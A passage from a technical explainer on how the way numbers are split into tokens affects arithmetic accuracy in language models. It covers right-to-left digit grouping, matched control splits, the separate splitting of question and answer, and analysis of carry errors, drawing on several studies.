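    groups = []
    while digits is not empty:
        n = length(digits)
        pick k from 1, 2, 3 (k at most n)
            with probability T(n - k) / T(n)
        move the first k digits into groups as one token
    return groups
```

The probability of a split is the product of these fractions. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves *T*(0)/*T*(*n*), or 1 in 274 for every split of a ten-digit number.

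*Broken Tokens?* gives this algorithm for text in general, with a proof, but applies it inside each canonical token separately, which keeps every old boundary. The split 830, 208, 0 can become 8, 30, 208, 0 but never 8, 302, 080. For a ten-digit number, this version can produce only 4 × 4 × 4 × 1 = 64 of the 274 splits, and grouping from the right isn't among them. Running the algorithm on the whole string of digits makes all 274 possible. Steger and colleagues found a different fault in a popular method that repeatedly cuts a random token in two. It favours some splits over others and can never produce certain ones.

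The safest way to insert the new split is to tokenize the whole prompt normally, find the tokens that belong to the number, and replace only those IDs. Tokenizing the pieces of the prompt separately can change the tokens next to the number, for example by detaching a space. Decoding the edited list of IDs should return the original prompt, character for character. The researcher then has to pass the IDs directly to the model, because converting them back to text and retokenizing will silently restore the canonical split. The canonical condition should go through the same code, and its answers should match those from an ordinary text prompt.

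The special tokens that mark the start and end of each chat turn should keep their usual form. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, left them unchanged so that any effect would come from retokenizing the task text and not from breaking the chat format.

Hugging Face instead added a right-to-left rule to the tokenizer, ahead of its usual rules. Every number in the prompt then gets the new split automatically, including those in worked examples. The published rule depends on detecting the end of the number. It doesn't match 12345kg, because a letter directly follows the last digit, so the usual left-to-right rule applies. It also groups the digits after a decimal point from the right, which is the wrong direction for place value. Plain sums of whole numbers avoid both problems.

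### Right-to-left grouping in fixed models

*Broken Tokens?* tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. One of the problems was 8492079913 + 4877278482.

| | Canonical split | Forced split |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 849, 207, 991, 3 | 8, 492, 079, 913 |
| Second number | 487, 727, 848, 2 | 4, 877, 278, 482 |

The model was instructed to give only the result. Accuracy was 36.5% with the canonical split and 70.2% with forced right-to-left grouping. The model must have solved at least 337 problems only with the forced grouping, so luck cannot explain the difference. The question had the same characters and the same number of tokens in both conditions, which also rules out two of the side effects that complicate separator tests.

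The overall figure combines addition and subtraction, but most of the gain probably came from addition. If the numbers were spread evenly over the ten-digit range, about 60% of the sums would have eleven digits, while only about 21% of the differences would have fewer than ten. Left-to-right grouping would therefore misalign the answer with the question far more often in addition.

Hugging Face's results support the same conclusion. Most of that study compared models trained from scratch with different tokenizers, but a short final experiment kept the model fixed. Llama 3 8B Instruct was given arithmetic problems of various lengths, along with a few worked examples, with the digits of every number regrouped from the right. Average accuracy on addition rose from 69.9% to 79.1%, but accuracy on subtraction, multiplication and division did not change significantly.

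The nine-point gain is much smaller than the one in *Broken Tokens?*, but the average includes many sums that both groupings split the same way. When the answer had more digits than the addends, the difference between the groupings rose and fell in a three-digit cycle. The canonical split did slightly better when the addends' length was a multiple of three. Right-to-left grouping did better with one more digit and better still with two, and the gap shrank again at the next multiple of three. The positions of the token boundaries follow the same cycle, so they explain the pattern better than a general effect of altering the tokens would.

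Hugging Face also tried forcing single-digit tokens on the same Llama 3 model, and accuracy dropped quickly once the numbers had more than a few digits. Yet single-digit tokens line up perfectly by place value, and among the models trained from scratch, the one that used them was the best at arithmetic. It scored 14% on five-digit problems, compared with 3% for the model that grouped digits in threes from the left. Hugging Face attributes the drop to Llama 3 never having been trained on numbers split into single digits, which is the most likely explanation.

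### Splits that the model never saw in training

The main weakness of strict retokenization is that it produces unfamiliar token sequences, which can lower accuracy on their own. When a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, a token of one or two digits appears in ordinary training text only at the end of a run of digits, so the model may have learned to treat a short token as a sign that the number is over. In 8, 302, 080, each token is common, but the short one comes first. Grouping from the right breaks the usual pattern at most once per number, whereas splitting a ten-digit number into single digits breaks it nine times. This may be why Llama 3 handled the first and not the second.

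Most of the evidence on how well models handle unfamiliar splits comes from words. *Broken Tokens?* re-split the prompts of 20 benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, reading and mathematics, in three instruction-tuned models. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

| Model | Kept with random splits | Kept with single characters | GSM8K, canonical | GSM8K, random splits |
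|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0% | 70.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9% | 50.8% |

Accuracy tended to fall more when a split added more tokens. Llama 3.1 8B lost nearly 12 points on word problems with random splits, but it gained almost 34 on ten-digit arithmetic when the digits were grouped from the right. Unfamiliar splits evidently hurt this model's accuracy, but in the arithmetic test the benefit of the new grouping far outweighed that harm.

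Steger and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that lack of practice causes the losses. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words contains the most b's, using only canonical splits. The model then scored 94% on questions with canonical splits and 29.8 points less on questions with uniformly random splits. When they fine-tuned the same model on random splits instead, its accuracy was 6 points higher on random splits than on canonical ones, so the random splits were evidently no harder in themselves. This training doesn't solve the problem for retokenization, though, because it changes the model's weights, which the method is supposed to hold fixed.

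### Which models cope best

How well a model handles an unusual split depends heavily on its training stage. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, often produces garbled output after one. *Broken Tokens?* gave base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 their prompts one character at a time, and the replies contained strings such as "haviin" and "hoome". At most 32% of the words were on a list of 10,000 common English words. Most of the improvement came with supervised instruction tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of instructions and good responses.

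Further tests on a small Llama model suggest that the important factor is a clear marker between the instruction and the response. After instruction tuning with the usual chat format, 79% of the words in the model's replies were on the list, compared with 7% after tuning on the same pairs with no markers between them. This is a good reason to study arithmetic using an instruction-tuned model with its normal chat format, even if the research question is about what the model learned in pretraining.

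The base models processed unusual splits better than their output suggested. When *Broken Tokens?* tested Llama 3.1 8B on repeating single words split into single-character tokens, the base version got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. But when the models had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but split unusually, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to chance. Both versions apparently treated unusual splits as misspellings. The base model imitated these supposed mistakes in its output, while the instruction-tuned model still answered in normal English.

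This confusion could do more harm with numbers than with words. A reader can restore a misspelled word because only one correct spelling fits, but any string of digits is a possible number. If a model takes 8, 302, 080 for a typing error, it can't tell which number was meant, and any change to the digits changes the problem, as when GPT-3.5 added zeros to numbers with oddly placed commas.

Jain and colleagues followed OLMo 2 7B through its training and found a more gradual change. Its success on programming tasks with randomly split prompts rose slowly during pretraining and then jumped with instruction tuning, as did its success with canonical prompts. On the same tasks, the finished model did worse with random splits than with typing errors, although the two kinds of damage may not have been equally severe. Stronger models generally lost less from random splits, but the loss also depended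 on the model family. Qwen3 8B lost very little, while Gemma and Pythia models lost much more. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found a similar spread on school science questions tokenized one character at a time. Gemma 2 9B lost 3.5 points and Llama 3.2 3B lost 35.8. They attribute robustness to the early layers, where models rebuild the usual tokens from the characters.

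The effect of random splits also varies by language. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks across 27 languages. The splits cut accuracy by an average of 24% of its normal value in Llama 3.1 8B, 11% in Qwen3 8B and 10% in Gemma 3 12B. English was among the less affected languages, and accuracy fell more in languages that the tokenizer already broke into many pieces. Larger models lost somewhat less accuracy, with the loss on maths word problems falling from 21% in Qwen3 4B to 16% in Qwen3 14B.

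The two models that coped best in these comparisons, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, give each digit its own token, so their numbers have no alternative splits to test. Llama 3.1 does allow the test, but it was the least robust of the three. Results on words also don't show that a model can read numbers split in unusual ways, because context helps it guess a broken word far more than a broken number. Researchers therefore need to measure familiarity with these splits on the numbers themselves.

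### Testing whether the model can read the number

The simplest check is a copy test, in which the model receives each number from the arithmetic problems in the same split and prompt format and has to repeat it. The instruction for words in *Broken Tokens?* was to repeat each one while correcting any typos, but the instruction for numbers must leave out the typo correction.

The results put a rough limit on how many addition errors misreading can cause. If the model miscopies 1% of the numbers under the new split, misreading should cause errors in only about 2% of sums with two addends, so a 30-point drop in accuracy would need another explanation. This assumes that the model reads numbers as well when adding as when copying, which may not be true, because a model can copy the tokens 8, 302, 080 one at a time without working out that the 8 stands for millions.

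In a harder version, the model has to write the number in another form, such as with a space between all the digits. This requires information about which digits each token contains and in what order. Another option is to ask the model how many digits the number has. Addition depends on this length because it determines the place value of the first token.

Scoring should cover the reply's token IDs as well as its text. If the prompt contains 8, 302, 080 and the model replies with 830, 208, 0, the text matches but the model has regrouped the digits. Regrouping is better evidence that the model read the number than a token-by-token copy would be, and it is visible only in the token IDs. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) asked open models to replace marked words in news articles, in more than 11,000 trials. Some replies contained the original word in a different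 split, such as un, bel, ievable for unbelievable. Ayoobi and colleagues interpret this as the model treating the new tokens as a new word. Even if they are wrong about the cause, a model can evidently produce the same characters in a different split without being asked to.

Base models may fail a copy test only because they write badly after an unusual split. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring probabilities instead of collecting replies. They showed OLMo 2 7B a passage in a random split, stated that the next passage was identical, and recorded the probability of each token as the passage appeared again in its canonical split. Including the re-split copy lowered the average surprise from about 2.5 nats per token to about 0.06, which corresponds to raising the typical probability of the right token from 8% to 94%. The same measurement would work for numbers, and random digits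 would be a stricter test than prose because the model can't guess them from context.

### Random splits with the same number of tokens

A model may pass a copy test with a split that is still too unfamiliar for arithmetic, so a second control compares that split with others that are equally unfamiliar. If accuracy falls by the same amount under all of them, unfamiliarity is enough to explain the drop. If accuracy rises under right-to-left grouping and falls under the others, the position of the boundaries must matter.

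Control splits should have the same number of tokens as the split they are compared with. Uniformly random splits of a ten-digit number average 6.4 tokens, compared with four for the canonical split, and only 10 of the 274 possible splits have as few as four. Without correcting for this difference, a comparison would mix the effects of moving boundaries and adding them. Steger and colleagues describe a way to sample splits of long texts with a fixed number of cuts. For numbers this short, the researcher can list all the splits with the right number of tokens and pick from the list.

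Ghosh and Jyothi used a control of this kind for words, keeping only random splits whose token count was within 5% of the canonical split's. They conclude that the loss largely persisted, but their figures are more mixed. With splits up to 5% longer, accuracy fell by about three points on average, but in English it fell only from 88.0% to 87.9%. A split that adds so few tokens to a long passage usually changes few boundaries, so the control also made the disturbance milder. Numbers avoid this problem because going from 849, 207, 991, 3 to 8, 492, 079, 913 moves every boundary and adds no tokens.

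Ten-digit numbers allow an even closer match. Besides the two regular groupings, eight splits use four tokens. Five of these have exactly one short token before the end of the number, just as right-to-left grouping does:

| Lengths of the tokens | 8492079913 becomes |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, 3, 3 | 849, 2, 079, 913 |
| 3, 3, 1, 3 | 849, 207, 9, 913 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 84, 920, 799, 13 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2 | 849, 20, 799, 13 |
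| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 849, 207, 99, 13 |

These control splits depart from the usual pattern about as much as right-to-left grouping does, but most of their boundaries don't fall where commas would. They are still an imperfect control, because only right-to-left grouping produces the groups familiar from numbers written with commas. Giving both addends the same control split, such as lengths of 2, 3, 3 and 2, would help, because the tokens of the two numbers would line up with each other without matching the comma groups. If such a split also beat the canonical one, familiarity with comma-separated numbers would be a poor explanation for the gain.

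Neither *Broken Tokens?* nor Hugging Face included matched random splits in its arithmetic tests. This control is less important for their main result, a rise in accuracy, than it would be for a fall, but it is very important for Hugging Face's result with single digits. When a test uses several random splits of each problem, the answers to one problem are not independent, so the analysis should average them before comparing problems.

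### Worked examples in the new split

The remaining remedy is to make the split more familiar to the model without training. Steger and colleagues tried this by giving a frozen Llama 3.1 8B ten solved examples in each prompt. When the examples had canonical splits, accuracy on the letter questions was 83.9% for canonical questions and 70.3% for randomly split ones. With randomly split examples, the scores were 85.0% and 81.7%, so the gap shrank from nearly 14 points to about 3. The benefit was smaller and less consistent on six general question-answering sets. Randomly split examples seem to help most when the task depends on what is inside the tokens, as arithmetic does.

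Ten examples are very few compared with pretraining, so if accuracy is still lower under the new split, the drop could still come from unfamiliarity. Testing with more examples gives a rough idea of how much of the drop unfamiliarity explains. If accuracy keeps rising with more examples under the new split but has levelled off under the canonical split, the model is still adapting to the format.

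Hugging Face reported that after a few right-to-left examples, Llama 3 also wrote its own answers in right-to-left groups, with no grouping errors. This matters for interpreting the results because the new split changed the tokens the model had to produce as well as the tokens it read.

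## Splitting the question and the answer differently

A researcher can set how the question is split into tokens, but the answer's split depends on which tokens the model generates. When 8302080 is given as 8, 302, 080, Llama 3 may generate the sum as 11, 831, 536 or as 118, 315, 36, and both decode to the same text, 11831536. A retokenization experiment therefore has two variables, the question's split and the answer's split, and a researcher who sets only the question's split may change the answer's without noticing.

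The answer's split determines what each forward pass must compute, because the model produces one answer token per pass. To write 118, it must work out three digits at once, including any carry into the third. To write 11, it must work out only two digits, but it needs a different carry, the one into the second digit. The question's split determines where the model finds the digits it needs.

### The four combinations

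Crossing the two variables gives a two-by-two design. The table applies it to 8302080 + 3529456.

| | Answer from the left: 118, 315, 36 | Answer from the right: 11, 831, 536 |
|---|---|---|
| Question from the left: 830, 208, 0 + 352, 945, 6 | Misaligned. 118 is 83 + 35, which are only parts of the first tokens. | Misaligned. 831 is 302 + 529, and each of these is spread over two tokens. |
| Question from the right: 8, 302, 080 + 3, 529, 456 | Misaligned. 118 is 83 + 35, and each of these is spread over two tokens. | Aligned. Each answer token is the sum of two question tokens. |

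Changing either split alone leaves this sum misaligned, so an experiment that changes only one could miss a large benefit from changing both. This depends on how many digits the numbers have. The next table covers sums of two numbers of equal length.

| Digits in each addend | Digits in the answer | What regrouping changes | When the tokens are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | Question and answer | When both use the same grouping |
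| 7 | 8 | Question and answer | When both are grouped from the right |
| 8 | 9 | Question only | When the question is grouped from the right |
| 9 | 10 | Answer only | When the answer is grouped from the right |
| 9 | 9 | Nothing | Always |

A researcher can use these lengths to change how the question or the answer is split without changing the other. In 83020805 + 35294561 = 118315366, the nine-digit answer has the same groups from either direction, so any difference in results between the two groupings must come from how the question is split. In 812305118 + 430914552 = 1243219670, the addends have the same groups from either direction, and only the answer's split can differ.

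### Steering and checking the answer's split

Worked examples are the simplest way to control how the model splits its answer. Singh and Strouse wanted answers grouped from the right after plain questions, so their examples paired questions such as 3790206+6739555= with replies such as 10,529,761. With an open-weight model, a researcher can leave out the commas and force the token boundaries in the example replies instead.

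Open-weight models also allow a stricter method, blocking every token of the wrong length while the model writes. For an eight-digit answer grouped from the right, the software would allow only a two-digit token first and only three-digit tokens after that. But this gives away part of the answer. If the model is adding two seven-digit numbers, a two-digit first token reveals that the sum has an eighth digit. Allowing a first token of any length doesn't solve the problem, because a model used to grouping from the left will start with 118, continue with 315, and then be unable to finish with 36. A fairer solution is to state the answer's length in the prompt in all four conditions.

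Blocking tokens can also force the model to write answers it would otherwise almost never write. Researchers can check for this by recording how much probability the model gave to the allowed tokens before the software blocked the others. If that probability was close to zero, a wrong answer may be due more to the unfamiliar format than to bad arithmetic.

Whatever method a researcher uses to steer how the answer is split, they have to check the split using the token IDs the model produced. If the answer contains commas, the digit groups are also visible in the text. Some commercial services return a reply's tokens along with their probabilities, as OpenAI's did for Singh and Strouse.

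The model will probably write some answers in the wrong split. Dropping them can bias the comparison, since the model may use the requested split more often on easy problems. A careful report includes accuracy over all answers, accuracy over answers in the requested split, and the share of answers in that split.

### Repeating the problem or changing only the answer

Singh and Strouse tried all four combinations on GPT-3.5, in two versions of the test. In one version, the worked examples repeated the problem in the other grouping before answering it. For instance, the example reply to 3790206+6739555= was 3,790,206+6,739,555=10,529,761. Repeating the problem recovered nearly all the accuracy lost on plain questions, and more examples helped because GPT-3.5 then followed the format more often.

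Repeating a problem also gives the model more tokens to compute with, so Singh and Strouse included a control in which the model repeated the problem without regrouping it. They credit the recovery to the regrouping. They think GPT-3.5 can convert between groupings when it writes the conversion out, but doesn't do so within a forward pass.

In the other version, the model had to answer in the new grouping straight away. Using commas only in the answer recovered less of the lost accuracy. Singh and Strouse conclude that the model also needs to see the problem in the better grouping.

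A simple explanation is how the tokens line up by place value. An answer grouped from the right lines up with a plain addend only if that addend's length is a multiple of three, which in this test meant nine digits. Four of the nine combinations of addend lengths had no nine-digit number, so in those problems the new answer tokens lined up with neither addend. Repeating the problem with commas aligns the answer tokens with both addends.

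In the reverse combination, the question had commas and the answer was supposed to have none. GPT-3.5 followed this format in only 12 of 90 answers (13.3%) with one worked example, but in 89 of 90 (98.9%) with eight. The score with one example therefore mostly measures a different condition, in which both question and answer had commas, which is why the answers' format needs checking.

Accuracy in this combination fell as the number of examples rose, although more examples helped in the ordinary tests. With more examples, the model more often copied their plain answer format, and its plain answers were less accurate. So how the answer was split affected GPT-3.5's accuracy even when the question was already in the better grouping.

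### Training models with separate splits

In a model that has already been trained, a new way of splitting the answer into tokens always competes with what the model learned in training. Baeumel and colleagues avoided this by training small models from scratch and choosing the question and answer splits separately. The models added numbers of up to three digits, with sums below 1,000. Each number in the question was either three single-digit tokens or one whole-number token. The answer had the same two options, chosen independently, which gave four conditions. All the models had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, and the training loss covered only the answer tokens. They trained 720 models, with ten random starts for each of 18 combinations of training settings in each condition.

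A model that writes whole-number tokens picks each answer from 1,000 possibilities, while one that writes single digits makes three choices from ten. A random guess has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being right either way, but the training signal is different. Single digits are scored separately, whereas a whole-number token of 579 is scored as wrong when the answer is 578, even though two of the digits are right. This difference is why Baeumel and colleagues think the two kinds of model learn different tasks.

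In the main experiment, they reversed the digits, so that 347 became 743. The model then wrote the ones digit first, as people do on paper, and never needed a carry from digits it had yet to write. They repeated the experiment with the digits in normal order. The table gives average accuracy for the best saved versions of the models, five per condition with reversed digits and four with normal order.

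| Question tokens | Answer tokens | Correct, reversed digits | Correct, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% | 100% |
| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | 89.9% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that performance depends on how the answer is split, but their accuracies with reversed digits don't support this. Compared with using whole numbers throughout, splitting only the question raised accuracy by 13.6 points, and splitting only the answer raised it by 13.3. The results in normal order fit the conclusion better, since both groups with answers split into single digits reached 100% and the other two averaged less. These scores are noisy, though. When a model uses only whole-number tokens, reversing the digits just relabels the tokens, yet its scores in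 normal and reversed order differ by almost five points.

The conclusion also rests on how quickly and reliably the models learned. At the learning rate that Baeumel and colleagues highlight, both were similar among models with the same answer tokens, even when their question tokens differed. But the best models with mixed tokens used a learning rate ten times higher, so the similarity may depend on the training settings.

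Probes gave clearer support. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some value from a model's internal activity, in this case one digit of the answer. Baeumel and colleagues applied probes at the equals sign, just before the first answer token. In models with reversed digits and single-digit answers, the probes could read the digit that was due next, but they did little better than chance on the other two. In models with whole-number answers, all three digits became readable by the last layer. The question's split made little difference to this pattern. (A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the model may hold it in a form the probe can't read.)

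In the normal order, the first answer digit can depend on a carry from later digits, although training still rewards only the first digit at that point. The table shows how often probes recovered the later digits in models whose answers are split into single digits, where chance is 10%.

| Question tokens | Second answer digit, reversed | Second answer digit, normal | Third answer digit, reversed | Third answer digit, normal |
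|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

Baeumel and colleagues attribute the increase to the carry, because the models had to work out something about the later digits to get the first one. But the way the question was split also mattered a lot here. The second digit was readable 69% of the time when the question's numbers were kept whole and 29% when they were split into single digits. Commercial models write numbers in the normal order, so the claim that the question's split hardly affects a model's internal activity probably doesn't extend to them.

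This was a training experiment, so it can't predict what happens when someone retokenizes a finished model, but it helps explain what retokenization can't undo. A model trained to write three digits per pass has weights suited to that task, and making it write single digits at test time doesn't give it the training of a single-digit model. This may be partly why Llama 3 did so badly when Hugging Face forced it to use single-digit tokens. Large models use the same tokenizer for questions and answers, so separating the two as Baeumel and colleagues did would require training a new model.

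The same argument applies to comparisons between existing models, and it led Baeumel and colleagues to survey papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of four language-processing conferences. Eleven papers mentioned how the models tokenized numbers. Another 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use longer ones, without pointing out the difference. Of the rest, 20 tested only one kind of model, and 6 used models whose tokenizers Baeumel and colleagues could not determine. The 83 comparisons aren't necessarily wrong, since the effect may be small in some of them, but readers have no way to judge whether it is.

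### Looking ahead to later digits

The need to anticipate carries also affects trained models. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write numbers one digit at a time, and Llama 3 8B, which writes up to three digits at a time. The models added pairs of three-digit numbers, and the researchers used probes to try to read each answer digit just before the model wrote the answer's first token. All three digits were readable in Llama 3, which had to write them together. In Mistral and Gemma, the first digit was easy to read and the second was harder, and the probes' accuracy on the third never exceeded 24%.

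The proposed explanation is that the models look only one digit ahead. To write the hundreds digit, they add the hundreds column and check whether the tens column produces a carry. This works unless the tens digits add up to 9, as in 147 + 255. The first digit is then 3 or 4 depending on whether the ones column produces a carry, so a model that ignores the ones column can't reliably produce the right digit.

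To test this, Baeumel and colleagues wrote 100 sums for each type of carry. The table shows how often the first answer digit was right.

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the ones that stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
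| Tens add up to 9, with a carry from the ones | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, with no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% | 100% |

Mistral and Gemma made almost all their errors where one-digit lookahead predicts them. They still did better than the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have used some information from the ones column. One-digit lookahead is therefore too simple to fully explain how they add.

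The study also calculates that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 97.1% that Gemma achieved without a worked example. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the calculation treats all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9, so with random digits the rule would have to guess on about 10% of problems and would be right about 95% of the time.

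Llama 3 had no trouble with these carries because it generated all three digits in a single pass. To test carries between tokens, Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums, whose answers take two tokens. In 111382 + 111634 = 223016, a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds, because they add up to 9, and changes the last digit of the first answer token. Llama 3's accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in sums like this, but not when the carry started in the hundreds. With longer tokens, the model therefore has to look ahead in fewer places, but it doesn't look any further ahead. The study didn't test larger models, which may look further.

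Grouping these six-digit numbers from the right wouldn't help, because the groups are the same from either direction. For other lengths, changing the answer's split moves the group boundaries and so changes which carries are hard. In 8402080 + 3529456 = 11931536, an answer grouped from the right starts with 11. The next column is 4 + 5 = 9, so a model that looks one digit ahead can't determine whether to write 11 or 12. An answer grouped from the left starts with 119, and the next column is 0 + 2, which can't produce a carry. In this sum, grouping from the left therefore makes the first group easier to predict but loses the place-value alignment that grouping from the right provides.

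Comparing answer splits can easily mix up these two effects. To tell them apart, the researcher can check the column after each answer boundary and separately report results for sums in which any of these columns adds up to 9.

### Why the question's split still matters

*Broken Tokens?* nearly doubled Llama 3.1's accuracy by regrouping only the digits in the question. This may seem to conflict with the training results, which suggest that the answer's split shapes what a model learns.

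The two findings are compatible because the question's split can have a large effect on a trained model even if it had little effect on what the model learned. The weights are fixed after training, but the model still has to get the right digits from the question on each forward pass. If it has learned to combine tokens in matching positions, a misaligned question leads it to combine the wrong digits, however well it learned to add.

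The three-digit cycle in Hugging Face's results for Llama 3 supports this explanation. Right-to-left grouping helped most with addends of certain lengths, such as eight digits, where regrouping changes only the question if the answer is one digit longer. It didn't help when the addend length was a multiple of three, where regrouping changes only the answer. Llama 3 evidently gained from a better split of the question, but any benefit from aligning the answer was no larger than the harm from writing it in an unfamiliar way.

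GPT-3.5 seems to have depended more on the answer's split. Most of its errors in Buckley's test were probably on sums with ten-digit answers. Nearly all of these sums had two nine-digit addends, whose groups stay the same when commas are added. With commas, almost all of the errors on these sums disappeared. Unless the commas themselves helped, the improvement must have come from the answer's split. How much each split matters probably differs from model to model.

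*Broken Tokens?* may also have changed how both the question and the answer were split. The experiment set the question's tokens but compared the answers as text, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures how Llama 3.1 grouped the digits in its answers. According to the paper, models generally reply in canonical tokens however the prompt is split, but it doesn't report whether this holds for arithmetic. In Hugging Face's test, Llama 3 did reply in right-to-left groups, but only after seeing worked examples in that format.

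The interpretation of this result depends heavily on how the answer was split. All the numbers in the questions had ten digits. With canonical tokens throughout, question and answer line up whenever the answer also has ten digits, which would be about 60% of the problems if additions and subtractions were equally common. If the question is grouped from the right and the answer still from the left, they line up only when the answer's length is a multiple of three, which happens in about one problem in ten. In that case, forcing the new question split would have made alignment much worse, yet accuracy rose by almost 34 points.

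So either Llama 3.1 regrouped its answers too, or the new split helped for a reason other than alignment, such as making each token's place value easier to work out. The first explanation seems more likely because GPT-3.5 did worse when it read numbers grouped from the right and answered in plain digits. Repeating the experiment and saving the answers' token IDs would show whether Llama 3.1 regrouped them.

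## Comparing errors across splits

Wrong answers can be as informative as the score once a researcher has saved the answers' token IDs. An answer with one wrong digit lowers accuracy as much as one that is wrong throughout, and two splits can have the same accuracy for different reasons. An error caused by a token boundary should move when the boundary moves, while one caused by a difficult column of digits should stay in that column.

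### Locating the first wrong digit

The test set needs a fixed number of problems for each combination of addend and answer lengths. Random numbers won't provide this, because some combinations are rare. Balancing the combinations overrepresents the rare ones, so overall accuracy on the test set doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary sums.

For each wrong answer, the researcher compares the digits from left to right, the order in which the model generated them, and records the first one that differs from the correct answer. Later digits are less informative because the mistake is already part of the model's input when it generates them. This doesn't apply to digits in the same token, which the model generates all at once, so the record should include every wrong digit in the first wrong token. Answers of the wrong length need a separate category, since one missing digit shifts all the digits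 after it.

Take the earlier example of 11831436 as a wrong answer to 8302080 + 3529456.

| What to record | Value |
|---|---|
| First wrong digit | The sixth, 4 instead of 5 |
| Size of the error | 1 too low |
| Total of the next column, including any carry into it | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| Place in its token, grouped from the left | Last digit of 314 |
| Place in its token, grouped from the right | First digit of 436 |

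The column total is 13, so this is not a close carry error, which is a carry made when a column sums to 9 or missed when it sums to 10. The last two rows show that the same mistake falls at the end of a token under one grouping and at the start of a token under the other, so a researcher can't tell from one wrong answer whether the boundary mattered. That takes a pattern over many answers, compared with what chance would produce. In answers of seven to nine digits grouped in threes, between 33% and 43% of the digits come last in their token, so errors spread evenly over the digits would fall there that often.

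### Writing down predictions first

Almost any pattern of errors fits some explanation afterwards, so the researcher should write down what each hypothesis predicts before looking at the results.

| Hypothesis | Typical first error | Effect of regrouping the digits |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds single digits in columns | Off by one, just left of a column with a borderline carry | Errors stay in the same columns |
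| The model adds three-digit chunks in columns | Off by one, in the last digit of an answer token, when the next chunks add up to about 1,000 | Errors move with the token boundaries |
| The model combines heuristics | Depends on the rules | Errors follow the values of the new tokens |

The one-digit lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues proposed for Mistral and Gemma is a version of the first hypothesis. It predicts exactly which sums should make the models get the first digit wrong.

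It is harder to say which errors the heuristics hypothesis predicts. Nikankin and colleagues found units that respond to a result's approximate size and others that respond to patterns in its digits. A model with only a rule for size and a rule for the last digit would be weakest on a token's middle digit, and might write 325 instead of 315. One unit in their catalogue most strongly raises the probabilities of 5, 005 and 05. A model that relied on such units might write 5 where the answer needs 005, making the answer two digits too short. But if researchers can add rules after seeing the errors, heuristics can explain any pattern of errors. A fairer test would first measure the model's errors on sums in which each number fits into one token, such as 208 + 345, and use them to predict its errors on longer sums.

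Random problems may never trigger the error that a hypothesis predicts. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of small Qwen2.5 models, whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. Each of the ten finished versions solved all 3,000 of its random test sums, which had addends of up to 30 digits. But according to the reports on all ten, the procedure can fail when a run of five to eight columns each sum to 9. With random digits, about one column in ten sums to 9, so the chance that a run of five starts at any given column is about 1 in 100,000. To detect this procedure from its errors, a researcher would have to build such sums deliberately.

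### Why GPT-3.5 got the fourth digit wrong

To analyse GPT-3.5's errors, Singh and Strouse generated 100 addition problems for each of 13 combinations of addend and answer lengths, ranging from seven to nine digits. They tested all 1,300 problems with and without commas. The worked examples in each prompt had the same addend and answer lengths as the question, so the prompt indicated how long the answer should be. The table gives the results without commas, when the tokenizer grouped digits from the left.

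| Lengths | Problems | The answer's tokens line up with | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer longer than both addends | 400 | Neither addend | 33 (8.25%) |
| Answer as long as the longer addend, other addend shorter | 600 | The longer addend | At least 544 |
| All three equally long | 300 | Both addends | At least 244 |

The last two rows contain 56 errors in total. Singh and Strouse don't say how many are in each row, so each minimum is calculated as if all 56 were in that row.

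In 365 of the 367 failures in the first row, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The fifth, sixth or seventh digit was sometimes wrong as well. The other two answers were invalid or had the wrong length.

The sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 shows why the fourth digit is prone to errors. The first tokens of the addends give 830 + 352 = 1182, but the first answer token holds only 118. The leftover 2 moves to the next token, where the carry from 208 + 945 = 1153 turns it into a 3. The next two digits, 1 and 5, come from the remaining 153. So to write 315, the model has to join the last digit of one pair's sum to the first two digits of the next pair's sum. All 400 problems have this difficulty because the answer is one digit longer than the longer addend. The answer's fourth digit is therefore in the same column as that addend's third digit, which is in the previous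 token.

GPT-3.5's errors in the fourth digit were of all sizes, with off-by-one errors only slightly more common. If the model had only missed the carry, it would have written 2 instead of 3, and the fourth digit would usually have been one too low. The model seems to have lost the leftover digit itself.

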